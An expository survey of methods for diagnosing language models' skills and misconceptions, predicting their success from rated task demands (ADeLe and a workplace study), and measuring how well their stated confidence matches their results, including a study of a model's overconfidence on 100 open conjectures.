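In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) kept DINA's yes-or-no skills. They analyzed 2,765 models' answers to 903 of the hardest problems in MATH. To draft the Q-matrix, they grouped the problems and their solutions by similarity of meaning, which gave 28 skills. Their algorithm then revised the draft wherever a different set of skills fit the models' answers better. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, so the algorithm updates one skill at a time instead of comparing every profile.

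The fitted guess rate averaged 0.15. The reported average slip rate is 0.53, but the symbol used for that figure was defined earlier as the success rate, which would make the slip rate 0.47. Either way, a model with every skill that a question supposedly needs still gets it wrong about half the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain so many failures. The Q-matrix may lack some necessary skills, the problems may differ in difficulty in ways that 28 skills don't capture, or the models may be applying wrong methods, and the slip rate doesn't separate these causes.

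Before fitting the model, Liu and colleagues removed the 421 questions that fewer than 5% of models had answered correctly, because such questions do little to distinguish models by skill. Most of them may simply be very hard. But if nearly all models shared a misconception, they would also get the questions it affects wrong, and removing those questions would remove the evidence of it.

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study of financial knowledge. Three finance experts wrote 210 questions on 70 concepts from China's accountancy examination, and 30 language models answered them. Instead of DINA, the researchers used a method that breaks the table of answers and the Q-matrix into shared underlying factors. They found that Doubao was strong on Chinese regulations and Gemini on topics such as leases and debt restructuring, although the two had similar overall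 scores on an existing financial benchmark. But with an average of only three questions per concept, one lucky answer can greatly change the estimate of a model's skill on a concept.

### When a misconception looks like bad luck

All these studies begin with a table of right and wrong answers. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models, scoring a correct answer as 1 and an "incorrect or incomplete" one as 0. A blank, a wrong random guess and a confidently held falsehood therefore all receive the same score.

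Suppose a system picks one particular wrong option 90% of the time on a four-option question, so it is right at most 10% of the time. If the question's guess rate is 0.25, DINA gives every system at least a 25% chance of success (assuming that people with the skills do better than guessers). The closest description DINA allows is that the system lacks a skill and has been unlucky. Over ten such questions, a true guesser would get every one wrong 5.6% of the time, compared with 35% for a system that is right 10% of the time.

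The model can also treat the misconception as a feature of the question instead of the systems that hold it. If most systems that lack the skill choose the same wrong option, the estimated guess rate for that question will fall towards 0.1. This improves the fit but distorts the diagnosis of systems that are only guessing. With a slip rate of 0.1, a lucky right answer should multiply the odds that a system has the skill by 3.6 (0.9 ÷ 0.25), but with the lower guess rate it multiplies them by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

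SkillEval's book-trading question may be an example. BBH's object-tracking questions usually offer three, five or seven options, so blind guessing would succeed at least 14% of the time, but only 10% of the models with neither skill got the book-trading question right. An attractive wrong option or chance could explain the shortfall, but nobody can tell which without knowing which options the models chose.

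Partial knowledge causes a related problem. Suppose an analyst splits the leap-year rule into two skills: testing whether a year is divisible by four and handling the exception for century years. Someone with neither skill guesses and is right about 1900 half the time, while someone with only the divisibility test is always wrong about it. DINA gives both people the same guess rate. SkillEval's constraint requires it to predict at least as much success for the person with the divisibility test, even though that skill lowers accuracy on this question.

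### Misconceptions as traits of their own

Tatsuoka designed her "rule space" method to detect wrong rules as well as missing skills. For each faulty rule, the method works out which test questions a pupil following it would answer correctly. It then places that pattern of answers on a map with two coordinates: the overall ability the pattern suggests, and how unusual the pattern is for someone of that ability. The pupil's actual pattern is placed on the same map, and the nearest rule is the diagnosis. A pupil who follows a rule but makes one slip will still land close to it.

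The method needs only a record of which answers were right, so it can detect a misconception that causes errors on some questions but not others. The leap-year rule-follower's errors, for example, form a recognisable pattern. But the method can't distinguish two faulty rules that cause errors on the same questions, such as the two subtraction bugs that give wrong answers to every borrowing problem.

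Other psychometricians changed the formula for the chance of success. The Bug-DINO model turns DINA round: its hidden traits are misconceptions, and its Q-matrix shows which questions each of them affects. The chance of a right answer is $1 - s$ for someone with none of the relevant misconceptions and $g$ for someone with at least one. The SISM model (Simultaneously Identifying Skills and Misconceptions) includes both kinds of trait. Let $\eta_{ij}$ again be 1 if person $i$ has all the skills that question $j$ needs, and let $\gamma_{ij}$ be 1 if that person has at least one misconception affecting it. Then

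$$P(\text{right}) = h_j^{\,\eta_{ij}(1-\gamma_{ij})}\; \omega_j^{\,\eta_{ij}\gamma_{ij}}\; g_j^{\,(1-\eta_{ij})(1-\gamma_{ij})}\; \varepsilon_j^{\,(1-\eta_{ij})\gamma_{ij}}.$$

For any one person, three of the four exponents are zero, so the formula reduces to one of four success rates. The rate is $h$ for someone with the skills and no misconception, and $\omega$ for someone with the skills and a misconception. A person who lacks a skill succeeds at rate $g$ without a misconception and $\varepsilon$ with one. On the four-option question, a guesser would have $g = 0.25$ and the system drawn to the wrong option would have $\varepsilon \le 0.1$. On the question about 1900, the guesser would have $g = 0.5$ and the rule-follower $\varepsilon = 0$.

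SISM still scores answers only as right or wrong, so evidence of a misconception builds up slowly. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each wrong answer is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 times as likely from someone with the misconception as from a guesser, and 21 wrong answers in a row would favour the misconception by 46 to 1. An analyst who also knows which option the misconception predicts needs far fewer answers. Someone with the misconception picks that option 90% of the time and a guesser picks it 25% of the time, so each such choice is 3.6 times as likely from someone with the misconception, and three of them favour the misconception by 47 to 1.

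Bradshaw (2011), in *Combining Scaling and Classification*, presented a model that uses this, called Scaling Individuals and Classifying Misconceptions (SICM). It gives each pupil an overall ability score and, for each misconception, a probability that the pupil holds it. In the model, a pupil who holds a misconception is more likely to choose the wrong options that go with it. Bradshaw and Templin, in *Combining Item Response Theory and Diagnostic Classification Models*, later applied SICM to real test data and ran simulations, in which its estimates were reasonably accurate for large-scale tests. Elbulok adapted a multiple-choice version of DINA to measure skills and misconceptions together from the wrong options that pupils choose.

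No published study appears to have fitted rule space, SICM, Bug-DINO or SISM to the answers of language models. Researchers have tested pupils and students, as in Morphew's work on how engineering students' misconceptions about physics persist over time. Language models have helped to write the Q-matrices, though. Tamboli and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a language model proposed the misconceptions behind each of 26 questions on thermodynamics. On about 600 sets of responses, the best version of the language model's matrix fitted better than the experts' matrix.

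In principle, an evaluator could fit these models to AI systems' answers. The evaluator would have to record which option each system chose, not just whether it was correct, and write wrong options that correspond to particular misconceptions.

When SICM assigns a 95% probability to a misconception, the analyst can be fairly sure that the pupil or system has it. That probability doesn't measure how confidently the pupil or system would answer. As with a bug library, an evaluator would have to record a language model's token probability for the predicted wrong option separately.

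## ADeLe: matching a system's abilities to a task's demands

Most cognitive diagnosis models treat a skill as something a system either has or lacks, so "algebra" gets the same entry for a school exercise and an Olympiad problem. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") instead rates each question's demands and each system's abilities on a set of scales. A system will probably fail a question that demands more than its ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and tested it with 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Nature published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

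### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate number, "unguessability", gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

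Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high or beyond), with three example questions per level. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task may be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

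The levels are meant to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level $l$, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The Sally-Anne example doesn't fit this rule, since most adults answer it correctly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the levels using test-takers' success rates, which a language model helps adjust to the world population.

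GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, a total of 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each item, and settled larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the rubrics much as the researchers would. But a question can be hard for a language model for reasons that neither the researchers' ratings nor GPT-4o's would reflect.

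### Reading an ability off a success curve

To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by demand level and calculate the system's success rate at each level. A question that needs little scientific knowledge may still be hard for another reason, so at each level they keep only the questions that don't have a higher demand on any other scale. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

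They then fit a curve that falls as the demand $d$ rises:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}.$$

Here $k$ is the steepness of the curve and $a$ is the ability, the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time. In practice, ADeLe uses the area under the curve as the ability, which is almost the same number for a capable system. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it should succeed more than half the time at level 4 and less than half the time at level 5.

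The evaluator's choice of questions affects an ability level much less than it affects a score. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of those 3,785 questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The ability estimate also uses only that system's answers, whereas SkillEval fits its skill levels to the answers of thousands of models together.

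Across the 15 models, knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason before answering did better on the logical and quantitative scales. More surprisingly, they also did better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that ability.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the matching step with a system that has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The last column below is calculated separately for each scale, with an assumed steepness of $k = 1.5$.

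| Scale | Ability | Demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | No demand to meet |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 99% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | No demand to meet |

The system is predicted to fail because its ability on the second scale is two levels below the demand, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this. Someone who compared only the averages, an ability of 2.25 against a demand of 1.25, would have predicted success. The profile also suggests what would help, such as an easier version of the question that demands only level 1 on the second scale.

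### Predicting success on new questions

To make the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) for each system. Its only inputs are a question's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

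The first number in each cell below is a ranking score like SkillEval's. It measures how well the predictor ranks successes above failures, and guessing would score 0.5. The second is the calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 systems, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
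|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model, but they are better calibrated and require far less computation. Training the demand predictor took about four seconds per system, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

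The demand predictor's advantage in ranking holds on new benchmarks, but its size varies by system. The predictor scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, against 0.74 for the fine-tuned model. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 systems, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues think the strongest systems are harder to predict partly because the battery contains too few very difficult questions. They planned to add more in a second version, but the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), still described the first version in May 2026.

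Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, claims in its account *ADeLe* "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This seems to be a misreading of the two models' ranking scores on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87 in the preprint. Their scores on new tasks were 0.85 and 0.84. A ranking score is also different from the percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be correct 71% of the time but have a ranking score of only 0.5.

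### Eight capabilities for workplace tasks

The 15 models in the preprint date from early 2025 or earlier. Microsoft's account also mentions GPT-5, and *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) applies a similar method to newer systems. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues wrote their own rubrics for 18 capabilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 questions. They dropped two capabilities on which the two raters didn't agree. Many of the other 16 tended to occur in the same questions, so they merged the 16 into eight.

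Instead of fitting one curve per scale, they estimate all eight capabilities at once from the pattern of successes and failures. For each capability that a question needs, the model takes the margin between the system's level $c_k$ and the demand $d_k$. It then combines the $K$ margins in a way that gives most weight to the smallest:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-(c_k - d_k)}\right),$$

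where $\alpha$ is a constant shared by all systems. As an illustration, take Zhou and colleagues' example again and set $\alpha = 0$. The two margins are −2 and 3, and the formula gives a 21% chance of success. Simply averaging the margins would give 62%.

Prunty and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover known capability levels. They simulated 20 systems, and the correlation between true and estimated levels averaged 0.84 across the eight capabilities. As they acknowledge, they used the same formula to generate and analyse the data, so the test can't show that real systems follow that formula.

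They then profiled six real systems: three Gemini models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. The table gives averages over the six, with a margin of error of one standard deviation. The last column shows how strongly each estimate is tied to another.

| Capability | Questions that need it | Accuracy on them | Estimated level | Highest correlation with another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 ± 0.37 | 0.27 |
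| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 ± 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 ± 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 ± 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 ± 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 ± 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 ± 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.73 |

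The systems had similar profiles, scoring highest on knowledge, language and social cognition and lowest on planning and on reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level. Its clearest lead was in planning, where it reached 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next system, Gemini 3 Flash.

The margins of error are smallest for the three weakest capabilities, but those are also the hardest to separate. With a correlation of 0.73, the model can't reliably distinguish failures caused by poor object permanence from failures with other causes. The extreme levels are also less certain than they look. No question demanded level 5 on any capability, so the average of 5.59 for semantic memory is above the range the questions tested. The simulated systems had levels centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so probably few or none were as high as 5.59 or as low as 0.29.

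To connect the profiles to jobs, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees. For each of their main work activities, employees picked the five most important capabilities and divided 100 points among those five. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability levels, weighted by those points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability for all 18 activities.

The employees rated how much each capability matters, not how much of it the work requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare systems and choose candidates for a trial, not as probabilities of success. Without demand levels, readers can't tell from the scores that an ability of 2 falls short of a demand of 4, as in Zhou and colleagues' example.

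### A wrong rule on an easy question

Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures are tied to identifiable demands is easier to deploy than a stronger one. The leap-year rule-follower fails predictably, but demand ratings would not help predict its failures. Deciding whether 1900 was a leap year requires the same knowledge and reasoning as deciding whether 2000 was, so the two questions should get the same ratings. A predictor that uses only the ratings must give both questions the same chance of success, although the rule-follower always gets 1900 wrong and 2000 right.

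Even when an ability profile correctly predicts failure, it doesn't predict which wrong answer will be given. For example, a profile can show that a pupil's subtraction ability is too low for 503 − 248, but not whether the pupil will write 345, 365 or something else. ADeLe and the workplace study both reduce each answer to success or failure, and neither records the system's confidence. One of ADeLe's scales covers knowing the limits of one's knowledge, but it rates how much a question requires this, not how sure the system was of its answer.

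Zhou and colleagues' data cleaning may also have removed some questions that would have revealed confident errors. They asked GPT-4o to judge whether each question's official answer was accurate and whether the question was objective and clear. They dropped every question that got the lowest mark on any of these criteria, about 16% of the total. A researcher who reviewed 50 of the official answers that GPT-4o had marked as inaccurate agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in 62%. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 systems tested. If it was confidently wrong about a question, it might have marked the correct official answer as inaccurate, causing the question to be dropped and its own error to be missed.

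Another objection is that an ability level is only useful if success falls as demand rises, and language models sometimes fail on questions with low demands. The ADeLe preprint cites *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 Nature article by several of ADeLe's creators, for the observation that AI systems may solve very hard mathematical problems yet struggle with some basic arithmetic.

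ADeLe's success curves can't show such a pattern. Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this point half the weight in the fit, so the curve always falls. If a system succeeded on 70% of level-1 questions and 90% of level-2 questions, the curve would still show more success at level 1. Failures on easy questions can only make the curve start lower or slope differently. Zhou and colleagues describe its starting height as a kind of "base reliability", and suggest that early models start low because they are poor at following instructions.

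The battery isn't well suited to finding these failures either. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which leading models scored below 75%, to avoid too many trivial questions. The natural-science curve for Llama-3.1-405B has no data at level 1.

The extra scales answer part of the objection, because a question that looks easy may be demanding in another way. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each one right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. ADeLe records this difficulty on its scale for length. The random forest can also learn that success dips at low demand, because its predictions don't have to fall as demand rises.

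Neither feature helps when the ratings don't measure what caused the failure. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a short task that people find easy, so it would probably get low ratings on every scale, even though DeepSeek-V3 fails at it. Prunty and colleagues raise a related concern about jobs. People may need planning to write a program, while an AI system may do it by matching patterns, so ratings based on human work may describe the wrong demands.

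Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales, including scales for propensities, which describe what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe ratings in work on measuring propensities. A habit of applying the four-year rule to century years might fit better on a propensity scale than on an ability scale, because a system that is better at dividing by four would apply the wrong rule more reliably. The scale's rubric would have to name the rule, as a bug library does, before anyone could use it to predict that the system will call 1900 a leap year.

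## One hundred conjectures: stated confidence against results

ADeLe predicts from a question's demands whether a system will succeed. A researcher can also have the system state, for each question, the probability that it will be right, then compare those probabilities with the results. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

### Scoring a stated probability

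Suppose a system answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It states 60% on the other five and gets two right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps. If band $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\bar p_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$, then

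$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|.$$

In the example, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the bands are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better.

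The two measures can disagree. If the system had stated 60% on all ten questions, its ECE would be zero, because it got six of the ten right. But its stated confidence would no longer help a user tell the safer answers from the riskier ones, and its Brier score would rise to 0.24. The Brier score also rewards honest reporting of confidence. A system that believes it has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.30, which is worse, if it states 100%.

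The rule-follower always states 100%, and its ECE and Brier score on the six leap-year questions are both 0.5. The honest guesser has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE near zero over many questions.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can learn to predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly (recounted in Şenol, Bernard and Liu, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, 2026). Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions are well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and they note that models often lose this calibration afterwards.

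### Choosing and attempting the conjectures

Mathematicians now use language models on open problems, and a model that could predict which ones it can solve would save them a lot of time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. On 12 August 2026 they had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked for half to be little known and half somewhat known, and for only conjectures that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. The model stated a probability for each.

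Instances of the same model then worked on all 100 conjectures until 1 September, with access to the research literature and computational tools. A separate instance had to check each claimed solution before the researchers accepted it.

Khaitan and colleagues left 13 conjectures out of their main analysis. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, two by the model itself while drawing up the list and six by mathematicians. Three weren't clear true-or-false claims. The researchers had omitted a condition from each of the last two when writing them down, and the model's answers relied on the omission. In one, the wording allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation hold automatically.

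Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which would imply about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 earned by stating 50% every time. Stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.093. Across all 100 conjectures, the model solved 13 and its ECE was 0.494, so the exclusions make little difference.

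The model's probabilities were more useful for ranking the conjectures. It gave a solved conjecture a higher probability than an unsolved one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But this figure rests on only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, the 95% interval ran from 41% to 91%, which includes the 50% expected from chance. They also didn't report how much effort went into each conjecture, and extra work on the promising ones could have made the ranking look better.

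### Checking the proofs

No answer key existed, so the researchers translated the nine solutions into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement matches the original conjecture. To check this, one language model translated each Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original. This caught two mistranslations in an earlier draft.

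Lean's standard library also lacks much of the geometry involved, so many of the proofs assume some geometric facts. The abstract says this affects "a couple of questions", but the appendix lists assumed facts for eight of the nine solutions. The four results that needed no such assumptions all fall outside the nine. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need uniform literature searches to rule out rediscovery of known results, and that their paper does not show such searches took place. However, if any of the nine solutions failed, the model would have been even more overconfident.

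### How much the selection matters

The model chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so its ECE of 0.513 is a poor guide to its calibration in general. If it had also rated 913 nearly hopeless conjectures at 2% and solved 2% of them, its ECE over all 1,000 would have been about 0.045, even with the same failures on the conjectures it rated highly.

Selection can also make random errors look like overconfidence. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures, but rates 900 of them at 5% and the other 100 at 55%. Its average estimate is 10%, which is correct. But a list of only the conjectures it rates above 50% would contain only overestimates, because the model would solve about 10% of them after giving each a 55% chance. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra overestimates its chances on mathematics as a whole or makes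 large errors in both directions.

Neither point justifies the high estimates. If the model's 60% ratings were well calibrated, it would solve about 60% of the conjectures it rated that way, regardless of what it left off the list.

The model may also have inflated some ratings to fill a list of 100, since nearly half of the 87 conjectures were rated just above the required 50%. But without the 42 in the lowest band, the gap is slightly wider. The average stated probability for the other 45 is 70%, and the model solved 16% of them.

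The model was overconfident about what it could do. In most of its failures it made partial progress and claimed no solution, so these weren't confident wrong answers to the conjectures. Khaitan and colleagues describe a recurring mistake in which the model treated a plausible simplification of a problem as nearly a proof. The conjecture rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove. If the model makes this mistake regularly, a mathematician could predict which high ratings to distrust, but the study didn't test this.

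### Short questions and scientific forecasts

Calibration looks much better on short questions with known answers. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models stated a probability with each answer and took the test three times. One human volunteer also took it, with internet access and a minute per question.

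| Test-taker | Right answers | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it got more than two-thirds of the questions right. The human volunteer, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy but very different Brier scores, so accuracy doesn't determine how far a user can rely on stated confidence.

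The two best models beat the human by only 0.002, less than their own variation between runs, and one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also treated a refusal as a random guess at 25%, which affects the scores, and many refusals came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

A model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on another. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances and tested six models on the advances that came after each model's training data ended. When asked which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.022. When asked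 whether a result would appear by a given date, no model did much better than a coin toss, and their ECEs ranged from 0.16 to 0.31.

Some of the yes/no questions slightly altered a real finding, so the correct answer was "no". GPT-5.4 did no better on findings from before its cutoff (about 50%) than on later ones (49%). The task may therefore test whether a model can spot an altered detail as much as whether it can predict findings. People can do better, at least in AI research, where human participants got 73% of the yes/no questions on 100 advances right and GPT-4o, given the same evidence, got 52.5%.

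All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months for the best model and more than two years for GPT-4o. ECE would not show this, because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not whether the predicted dates are early or late.

### What an average hides

A model can have a perfect calibration score and still be overconfident on some topics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Suppose it answers 100 questions, all at 90% confidence. It gets all 80 questions about capitals right but only 10 of the 20 about citations, so its overall accuracy is also 90%.

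| Kind of question | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 80 | 90% | 100% | 10 points too low |
| Academic citations | 20 | 90% | 50% | 40 points too high |
| All | 100 | 90% | 90% | None |

The ECE is zero, but anyone who relies on the model for citations will be wrong far more often than the stated 90% suggests.

The remedy is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. Researchers call this multicalibration when the groups may overlap, so that one question can count as, say, both "history" and "about a rare name". *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) traces the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018. For every group $g$ and every stated confidence $p$, the condition is roughly

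$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in } g) \approx p.$$

In the example, if the model's stated confidence were corrected to 100% for capitals and 50% for citations, its Brier score would fall from 0.09 to 0.05 without any change in its answers.

An analyst has to know which groups to check. The leap-year rule-follower's errors stand out among century years, but an analyst who thought to check those years would already have guessed the faulty rule. Narrow groups also contain few answers, so their accuracy is uncertain. With only 20 citation questions, the 50% accuracy has a margin of error of about 22 points.

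Some methods search for the groups automatically. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a decision tree on the model's internal representations of questions to group those with similar over- or underconfidence, then recalibrates each group separately. This revealed underconfidence that did not show up in the groups the researchers had defined themselves. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) also uses a model's representations to learn where its confidence is too high or too low. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts with chosen groups and adds others.

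These methods can find a faulty rule's errors only if the representations separate the affected questions from the rest. They also correct the confidence without changing the rule, so the rule-follower would still call 1900 a leap year, but with lower confidence.

### Why models guess

Models seldom decline to answer, even though they often seem able to tell when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. When a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by declining. It therefore does best by always answering, even if it is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including all five behind SkillEval.

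They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should decline.

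Evidence from training supports part of the argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

This explains why models answer when they are unsure, but not why they would be sure of something false. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a model no reason to report its confidence honestly or to exaggerate it, because a guess earns the same whether the model honestly states 30% confidence or claims 100%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to other causes of overconfidence, including training on human feedback that rewards confident responses whether or not they are right. Kalai and colleagues themselves don't attribute every error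 to guessing.

If the same pressure produced both problems, models that decline more often might also have better-calibrated confidence when they do answer. Şenol and colleagues looked for this relationship in 14 models, using 3,000 questions the models probably couldn't answer, such as questions about invented entities or events after their training. They found no reliable link, though 14 models are too few to rule one out.

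The leap-year systems show how the proposed penalty treats the two kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The guesser gives each answer a 50% chance of being right, so it declines all six questions and scores zero. The rule-follower is certain every time, so it answers all six, gets three right and three wrong, and scores 3 − 27 = −24. The penalty separates two systems that ordinary scoring would rate equally, but the rule-follower would still give the same answers because it is certain of them. Training with the penalty might make it less certain about century years, but so might training on the correct answers.

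### Confident errors as "delusions"

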